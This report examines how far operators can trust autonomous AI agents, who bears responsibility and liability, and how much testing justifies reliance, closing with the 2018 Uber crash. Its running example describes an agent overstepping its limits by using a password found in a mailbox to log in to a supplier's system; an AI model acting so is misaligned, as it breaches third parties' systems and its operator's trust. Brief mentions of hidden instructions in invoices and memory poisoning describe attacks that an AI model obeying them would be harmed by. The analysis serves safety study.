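# Trusting autonomous AI systems before they are proven reliable, and who answers for what they do

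## What trust, reliability and responsibility mean here

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can act towards a goal as well as produce text. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and decides what it may access. Unattended operation means that an agent works while nobody watches its actions as they happen, and many operators now allow this for hours at a time.

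Suppose the owner of a small wholesale business gives an agent the logins for her accounting software and mailbox, and asks it to match the month's payments to her suppliers' invoices overnight. In the morning the accounts balance. But one invoice had been missing, and while searching the mailbox for it, the agent found a password that one of the supplier's employees had once sent the owner by mistake. The agent used the password to log in to the supplier's billing system and download the invoice.

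Authorisation here means permission for an action, which can come from the operator or from the owner of the system acted upon. The agent had neither kind when it logged in to the supplier's system with a password it had found. If the operator had told it to use any password it found, it would still have lacked the supplier's permission.

How much she was justified in trusting the agent when she went to bed is a separate question from who answers to the supplier for the login, though the two are easy to confuse. An operator can have excellent grounds for trusting a system and still owe somebody money when it goes wrong, or trust it recklessly and face no consequences.

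### Trust and reliance

People rely on plenty of things that they don't trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that trust, unlike mere reliance, depends on another person's good will and so can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits rather than his good will towards them. On Baier's first definition, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you out of ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to.

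By this standard, the wholesaler seems to rely on her agent much as the neighbours relied on Kant. Whether a language model could have anything resembling good will is contested, but she can rely on the agent without settling it. Baier counted firms among the "persons" one can trust, so the wholesaler may trust the company behind the agent in the full sense, and that company can betray her.

Baier's account of entrusting bears more directly on the case. One person gives another the care of something valuable and some discretion, within limits, over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, even if he meant well. In a footnote, Baier considers a child whose parent sends him to post a letter and who finds the mailbox sealed. The parent trusts him to bring the letter home, not to leave it on the ledge or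 go too far looking for another mailbox. The invoice agent also met an obstacle, and it went far beyond its discretion in looking for a way around it.

Baier thought that normal people can pick up the cues that mark such limits. An operator would need to test whether a given agent picks them up. She also noted that the more discretion the trusted party has, the harder it is to tell when they have failed, and the easier it is for harm to go unnoticed. An instruction such as "sort out the invoices" gives an agent a lot of discretion that the operator never decided to grant.

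### Calibrated trust and a system with no record

The standard account of trust in machines comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that may or may not follow from trust. For example, an operator may trust a controller but not have time to switch it on.

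Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, leads people to leave good automation unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. An operator has only evidence of what the system can do, so in practice calibrated trust means relying on the system as much as the evidence supports.

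A single level of trust in a whole system is often too crude. Lee and See used the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions. The wholesaler's agent may be very good at matching payments but poor at stopping when it meets an obstacle, and a record of balanced accounts is evidence only of how well it matches payments.

Lee and See distinguished three kinds of evidence on which trust in a system can be based. Performance is what the system does and has done, including its record of success and failure. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

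When a system is new, its users know more about its purpose than about its performance or process. The wholesaler has read on the product page that the agent is for bookkeeping, but she has no record of its performance on her own accounts. She also knows little about its process, because even the developer of a large language model cannot predict its future behaviour from its internal workings, and a log of past steps does not explain how the next one will come about. Well before language models, Lee and See wrote that trust can rest on a stated purpose early on, when there is little history to go by. In one experiment they cite, operators who had read a written description of what an automatic controller was for began with high trust of this sort. Research on trust between people suggests that trust with a single basis is fragile.

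Getting the missing record is awkward. As Lee and See pointed out, people cannot observe automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, unless they rely on it. They also tend to check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing through occasional faults. Unattended operation makes this worse. The wholesaler sees the balanced accounts and would learn of the login only by reading the log or hearing from the supplier. Ten quiet mornings would raise her trust whether or not the agent had overstepped on every one of the ten nights. (How many properly checked runs would justify it is a matter of statistics.)

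Limiting the harm a failure can do is another way to justify delegation. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) defined trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. On this view, the wholesaler could reasonably use an agent of unknown reliability if it could only read her accounts and draft a list of mismatches. How much she may trust it depends on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. This seems right as far as it goes, but it relies on the risk assessment being sound, and DeBardeleben conceded that no structure for bounding risk can make up for a badly underestimated one. The wholesaler, for example, probably thought of her mailbox as a place to look for invoices and did not consider that it also held other people's passwords.

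### Who controls what

The supplier's complaint could go to several parties, each with a hand on a different part of the system.

| Party | In the invoice case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that built and trained the model | Training, safety tests, the requests the model refuses, the release of new versions |
| Vendor | The firm that sells the bookkeeping product built on the model | The tools on offer, default permissions, approval prompts, logs |
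| Operator | The wholesaler | The task, the credentials, the reach of the agent, whether anyone watches |
| User | Whoever types the request, here the wholesaler again | The wording of the request, within the operator's limits |
| Outsider | The supplier | The locks on its own systems and nothing else |

One company can fill several of these roles. A developer that runs its own model in a test is also the operator. Lawyers and policy writers often say "deployer" for roughly what "operator" means here.

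The decision to log in does not appear in any row of the table. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, said in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that people set the goal and supply the means, and the agent determines how to get there. He argued that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that a human left in the instructions. That fits the invoice case and puts some of the responsibility on the wholesaler. But it gives less reason to think she could have closed the gap, because she would have had to think of the stray password beforehand.

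### Four meanings of "responsible"

Asking who is responsible for the login can mean asking what caused it. The agent's action was one cause. Others were the wholesaler's decision to give it access to her mailbox, the developer's training and the supplier's misdirected email. Listing these causes does little by itself to settle who should answer for the login.

Blame is narrower and depends on what a person knew or should have known, and on what she could have done about it. A wholesaler who ignored a warning about stray passwords deserves more blame than one who could not have foreseen the problem. Some philosophers argue that if nobody could have predicted or controlled what the machine did, there is a "responsibility gap", a harm for which it is fair to blame no one. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame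 for an automated system they had little control over.

Someone also has to explain the incident. The wholesaler owes the supplier an account of what happened, what the agent copied and whether it will happen again, even if she is blameless, much as a minister answers to parliament for a clerk's mistake. Finally, someone may have to pay, and that can be a party that had no part in what happened, such as an insurer.

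DeBardeleben's argument depends on the difference between the last two. In DeBardeleben's sense of the word, an accountable person knows that misusing authority may affect her own future, and this knowledge influences her before she acts. Giving an explanation is not enough. An agent has no job or professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

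DeBardeleben considers the obvious objection that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either. Courts and regulators go after the firms that make and use it, and perhaps that is enough. DeBardeleben accepts most of this but argues that a firm's liability has to lead to controls on the agent before it acts, or it will take effect only after the harm is done. Whether the prospect of liability does lead firms to install such controls is an empirical question, and the paper offers an argument but no data on it.

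In law, negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, but the claimant must still prove the harm and its cause. Vicarious liability is liability for the wrongs of someone acting on the defendant's behalf, as an employer is liable for an employee. It applies even if the employer took reasonable care, but only if the employee committed a wrong.

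That last condition is a problem for the most natural analogy, in which the agent is the wholesaler's night clerk. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers under a senior judge, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers unintended harm. The law firm Stevens & Bolton pointed out that this guidance does not bind the courts. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable. So the agent, unlike a clerk, commits no legal wrong for the wholesaler to be liable for. A contract will often settle who bears a loss between an AI provider and its customer. Where there is no contract, the answer often comes from the law of negligence, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. An outside supplier will usually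 have no contract with the developer, so a claim against the developer would depend heavily on what counts as reasonable care in building an agent.

### Why agents are harder to characterise than ordinary software

Reasonable care depends partly on what a careful person would have foreseen, and an agent's actions are harder to foresee than a conventional program's because the agent forms its plan as it goes. Conventional software can be erratic too, but it mostly follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, and a fault that appears once will usually recur under the same conditions.

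Reliability here means the probability that a system does its task, within its limits, over a stated number of runs under stated conditions. An agent that balances the accounts overnight but also makes an unauthorised login has failed, because it exceeded its limits. The definition specifies a number of runs because one run of an agent is weak evidence about the next.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They use "reliability" differently from this report, for a set of properties separate from the plain success rate. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as arithmetic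 rounding and server load.

Each task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because both are perfectly predictable. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Averaged over the tasks, the score was low for all 15 models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but perform them in varying order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways of reaching a solution.

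The wording of the task also made a difference. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of every instruction, because "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should produce the same result. Some models handled the paraphrases much better than others. Most handled tool failures well when the researchers caused them on purpose, and surprisingly, a broken connection affected them less than a reworded instruction. Two sets of tasks are a narrow sample, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Still, the study covers 24 months of releases, over which accuracy rose much faster than these properties did.

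This may not matter much for an assistant whose work a person reviews. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful in that role but unacceptable when its output takes effect unchecked. The sleeping wholesaler has chosen to let an agent act unchecked, possibly because of good experience with one whose work was reviewed.

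The same features trouble lawyers. The taskforce defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that "autonomous" in the consultation draft meant that the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited ability to control the output. The Law Gazette reported the taskforce's warning that "liability gaps" may emerge where a claimant has to prove causation and an autonomous system made the decision. If the agent, given identical instructions, would log in to the supplier's system on one night in five, it is hard to show that a better instruction would have prevented the login.

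A developer can replace the model underneath a product without changing the product's name. When Rabanser and colleagues compared models on general-assistant tasks, some of the most recent were worse than earlier ones at telling their own successes from their failures. The study did not track a single product through an update, but it suggests that a newer version can be more accurate and still give less useful warning of its errors. Updates may also shift responsibility. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that one of the taskforce's more surprising findings was that software updates could support a duty of care on the developer of an application. Lee and See found that an operator's trust adjusts only gradually when a system's capability changes. A run of nights without errors is evidence about the version in use, and the wholesaler has to test the next version to learn how much of that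 evidence carries over.

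## How much testing it takes to rely on an autonomous system

The wholesaler could have tested her bookkeeping agent before she relied on it. Suppose she had read its full log every morning and found that, for ten nights in a row, the agent had finished its work and stayed within its limits. She would still want to know how often it might fail.

If the agent fails on a fraction p of nights, and no night affects another, the chance of n clean nights is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails on 10% of nights would produce ten clean ones about 35% of the time, so her record is hardly evidence against that rate. An agent that fails on 30% of nights would do so less than 3% of the time. Statisticians conventionally rule out failure rates that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about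 −3, so beyond a few dozen nights this limit is very close to 3/n.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in the next 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The limit is an upper bound, and the agent's true failure rate may be much lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 runs would have no failures only about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%, which nobody can calculate without some belief, formed before the test, about how reliable the agent is.

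Bayesian statistics makes that earlier belief explicit. Suppose the wholesaler starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of 2n clean runs is 1/(2n + 1). The probability that n clean runs will be followed by n more is the second divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(2n + 1). That is 52% after ten runs and 50.1% after 300, so even after a long clean record, the agent has only slightly more than an even chance of repeating it.

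### From flight software to driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and in 1993 researchers examined in two papers whether anyone could show that software met such a standard.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that if a program has run for some period without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion more hours therefore has to watch a billion hours first, which is over 100,000 years. Even with prior knowledge, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe before starting that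 the program will reach the million. Littlewood and Strigini considered several grounds for such a belief, including a good development process, a record of similar products and mathematical proof, and concluded that even combined these would not make up for the missing testing.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated the test time for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait for a single failure is more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time.

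Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the required testing enough. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so engineers remove them first, and each later fix improves the program less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the program's mean time to failure at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

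Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If each version failed once in a million executions, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But engineers can confirm independence only by watching for joint failures, which takes as long as testing one ultra-reliable program. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this was partly because some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle.

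Driverless cars brought the calculation to a wider audience. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet was no worse on that measure. At the time, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

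That project became Waymo, whose robotaxis have now driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock named. Waymo reports over 270 million fully autonomous miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Over the 220 million miles through March 2026, the reduction in these more serious crashes was 94%, which Waymo puts at 47 fewer crashes. That implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had fifty, a difference too large to be due to chance.

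There is much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even driving that far without one would fall just short of the 95% standard. The rate on city streets may differ. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category also combines deaths with injuries. Waymo made the comparison itself, though Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed. Quartz also reports that analysts point out that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

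The RAND argument concerned proof before release, so Waymo's mileage does not refute it. Waymo accumulated most of these miles while carrying passengers. It calls the crash record "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready. In a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. He also said the conclusion assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

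### When to review an agent's work

Bookkeeping does not need the reliability of an aircraft. How much reliability the wholesaler needs depends on what a failure would cost her and what it costs to check. A simple rule is to review each run before it takes effect if

failure rate × loss per failure × share of failures that review catches > cost of a review.

The left-hand side is the average loss that a review prevents. Suppose a review costs $5 and catches 80% of failures. The wholesaler can then work out the highest failure rate at which it makes sense to stop reviewing, and use 3/n to find how many runs without a failure would establish that the agent is below that rate.

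| Loss per failure | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at one run a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 16,000 | about 48,000 | 131 years |
| $500 | 1.25%, or 1 in 80 | about 240 | 8 months |

If she can cap the loss at $500, she needs 200 times less evidence. She could let the agent prepare payments but not send them, or give it an account with only $500 in it. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommended designing the systems around critical software so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which no safety case could assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

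The numbers of clean runs in the table are cautious because they assume the highest failure rate consistent with the record. An operator who is willing to rely on averages could use the expected rate instead. That rate is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, given the uniform starting belief, and using it lowers the requirements to about 16,000 runs and 78 runs. Using the expected rate seems reasonable for a loss of $500, but it is harder to defend for a loss that would close the business, since she could not make it up over later runs.

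Review may also be too weak to make a dangerous agent worth using. After 300 clean runs, the agent could still have a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, with $100,000 at stake, review would cost $5 a run and still miss failures costing an average of $200 a run. On those terms, she should run the agent only if it saves her more than $205 a night.

The 80% is a guess that she would have to test, for example by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. A second agent would be a cheap reviewer, but agents built on the same model tended to fail together in recent experiments cited in Pan, Hong and Xie's September 2026 review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with human programmers. Two agents that each miss one failure in ten may together miss far more than one in a hundred.

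The rule also includes only losses that the wholesaler expects to bear. If her supplier has to pay for cleaning up after the login and cannot recover the money from her, she will leave that cost out and review less than the full harm would justify. Who is liable therefore affects how much evidence a self-interested operator will want before she stops checking.

### What tests of agents have measured

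To use the rule, an operator needs a failure rate for her own tasks, but she can usually find only a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. Rabanser and colleagues, whose study of 15 models came up earlier, argue that such a score leaves out most of what engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making mean by reliability. They divide what it leaves out into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics.

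Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by a similar route and at a similar cost. Robustness is whether the agent's performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instruction. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often the agent breaks a stated constraint and how bad the consequences are.

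The formula already given for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², comes from the variance in the outcome of a task that succeeds with probability p. That variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after a task how confident it was, then sorted the answers into bins. Their formula is

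calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, ȳ_b is the share of tasks in the bin that succeeded and c̄_b is the average stated confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and gets 75% of them right, and reports 60% on another 40 and gets half of them right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, their weighted average is 0.13, and the score is 0.87.

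An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time gets a perfect calibration score of 1, but its reports don't help the wholesaler choose which runs to check. For that she needs high discrimination, which is Rabanser and colleagues' term for the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. If discrimination were high, she could review only the nights when the agent reported low confidence and save most of the cost of review. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark, but not on the general-assistant tasks in the GAIA benchmark.

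The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, shows the same split. Over 24 months of releases, from GPT-4 Turbo to models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than other models, though their accuracy improved more than their reliability.

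The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. The safety formula multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, much as the review rule multiplies failure rate by loss. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer constraints than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for bookkeeping.

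The study by Rabanser and colleagues has several limits. A language model judged the violations, and it makes mistakes. The study used one software framework per benchmark, and another might give different results. Benchmarks can also contain errors. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so this study used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks included, agents looked more overconfident than they were, because the answer key marked some correct work as wrong.

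Five runs per task are enough to identify an agent that succeeds only some of the time. They provide little information about rare failures, since five clean runs of a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The study is good evidence that agents are inconsistent, but an operator cannot use it to establish the figures of 1.25% or 1 in 16,000 that the review rule requires.

### When a clean record misleads

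The 3/n limit assumes that test runs are independent. If 300 runs are 30 situations repeated ten times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 runs, which would put the limit closer to 10% than to 1%. Pan and colleagues show how much this can matter, using California's records of test cars dropping out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent. After accounting for that extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change.

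Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how much a system was used as well as how many incidents it had. In the same records, Waymo had 224 of these events and its rival Zoox had 58, but Waymo had driven so much further that its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Public incident reports for AI agents rarely include the total number of runs or hours. Pan and colleagues use such reports to classify causes but decline to calculate rates from them.

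A clean record covers only the version of the system that produced it. Pan and colleagues extend this to prompts, tools and permissions, so a change to any of them means retesting whatever it affects. If the vendor of the bookkeeping agent updates the model every month, each version gets only about 30 nightly runs, too few to rule out a failure rate of 9.5%. Some of the old evidence presumably carries over, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two versions of a program are. They also warned that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

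Faster testing can solve part of the problem. Butler and Finelli were generally pessimistic about testing, but they made an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can process one quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, even the aircraft standard requires only 16 days of testing. An agent that does bookkeeping once a night also receives input infrequently, so its vendor could replay thousands of past nights on copies of customers' accounts after every update. Someone would still have to judge whether each run was correct, which Butler and Finelli pointed out often takes longer than the run itself.

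Replayed nights also have to resemble future nights. Littlewood and Strigini emphasize that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another. For the wholesaler, the agent's behavior matters most when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing invoice. If that happens on one night in 50, then 300 clean nights include only about six obstacles, and the agent could still overstep at 39% of obstacles. It makes sense to create obstacles on purpose, as Pan and colleagues recommend, using broken tools, ambiguous instructions and misleading content. These tests measure the failure rate under stress. To estimate the everyday rate, the operator also has to know how often that stress occurs.

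These calculations don't apply if somebody is trying to make the agent fail. A failure that occurs once in a million random runs does almost no harm until an attacker finds the input that causes it and sends that input every day, perhaps as an instruction hidden in an invoice. More successful runs on genuine invoices would not have tested for such an attack. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study. Pan and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can plant material in an agent's memory or in the documents it retrieves to steer its later actions.

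Finally, a run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the wholesaler tests her agent with the same review that misses one failure in five, she needs 60,000 apparently clean runs instead of 48,000, or 300 instead of 240. This is the mild case, where every failure is equally likely to be caught. If she checks only whether the accounts balance, she will never catch an unauthorised login, and she can't put an upper limit on how often such logins happen, however many runs pass that check.

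### Whether the damage can be undone

Pan and colleagues adopt the four dimensions of Rabanser and colleagues and add two more for systems that act on the world or keep a memory. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system over time. Recoverability is whether they can detect, stop, contain or reverse a failure. They would measure recoverability by the average times to notice and to repair a failure, and by how often attempts to restore the earlier state succeed.

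Under the review rule, the loss from a failure is smaller if the failure can be reversed. The wholesaler can reverse a wrong entry in a few minutes the next morning, but a payment to a fraudster may be gone for good. Some failures cannot be reversed at all. Deleting the invoice that the agent downloaded would not undo the login, and the supplier may have to treat it as a break-in whatever she does.

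A cap on losses can also fail, and the rule is very sensitive to how often it does. Suppose restoring a backup limits the loss to $500 in 19 cases out of 20, but in the twentieth the restoration fails and the loss is $100,000. The average loss is then $5,475, so the tolerable failure rate drops from 1 in 80 to about 1 in 876, and the number of clean runs needed rises from about 240 to about 2,600. To show that restoration fails no more than once in 20 attempts, she would need about 60 successful practice restorations. These would be far easier to complete than 48,000 clean nights, and she could do them before giving the agent any access.

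The calculation holds only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the agent does. If the agent can delete the backups with the same login that it uses for the accounts, one mistake can destroy both. Pan and colleagues therefore want every consequential action to pass through a separate control that the agent cannot disable or alter. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much such controls reduce failures in the field, and that most of the studies they draw on are preprints using simulated tasks or artificial faults. There is still a stronger case for a cap than for trusting a short clean record, because an operator can test a spending limit or a backup without waiting for the agent to fail.

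## Two car crashes: the Uber test driver and the Tesla verdict

A person who watches the system and can take over is another kind of backup. Uber relied on one when it tested self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and watch, but she was looking down.

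The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB calls Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, the "vehicle operator". In the sense used here, the operator was Uber, which decided where the car drove and under what rules. Uber was also the developer, since it built the driving system.

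### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added radar, cameras, a laser scanner called a lidar and its own driving software. It was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit, when the radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
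| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and travelling along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
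| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software starts a gentle slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. It also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked her consistently as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. So as she crossed the road, it treated her as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or moving parallel to the car.

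By the time the software predicted a collision, steering could no longer avoid it, and stopping would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. If avoiding a crash required more than that, the software waited one second to let it check the hazard or the driver take over. It gave the driver no alert during that second. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

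Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber switched them off in self-driving mode because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic brakes avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had a stake in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's systems on in self-driving mode.

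Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

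### What Uber had decided beforehand

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person, which let it run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet for taking notes. The NTSB concluded that this change took away a safeguard and gave the driver more to do, including a task that required looking away from the road.

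Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while driving, but it dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Uber therefore knew that some drivers looked at their phones, and it could have found out how many by watching more of the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

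Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience doing so. Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan.

The most damaging finding may be that Uber knew about the danger of jaywalkers but tested software that did not account for them. Uber used motorised dummies to train its drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they met such people routinely. Volvo's automatic brakes were also turned off during the tests, which left the driver as the main protection.

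Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He accused the company of the same complacency as its driver, because it had removed the second person when the tests seemed to be going well. Those tests were weak evidence that the cars were safe. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, but it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that a car kills no more often than human drivers do. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times. Even if all of those trips were flawless, they would be compatible with a failure rate of one trip in 25.

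### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, after taking drugs that may have impaired her judgement.

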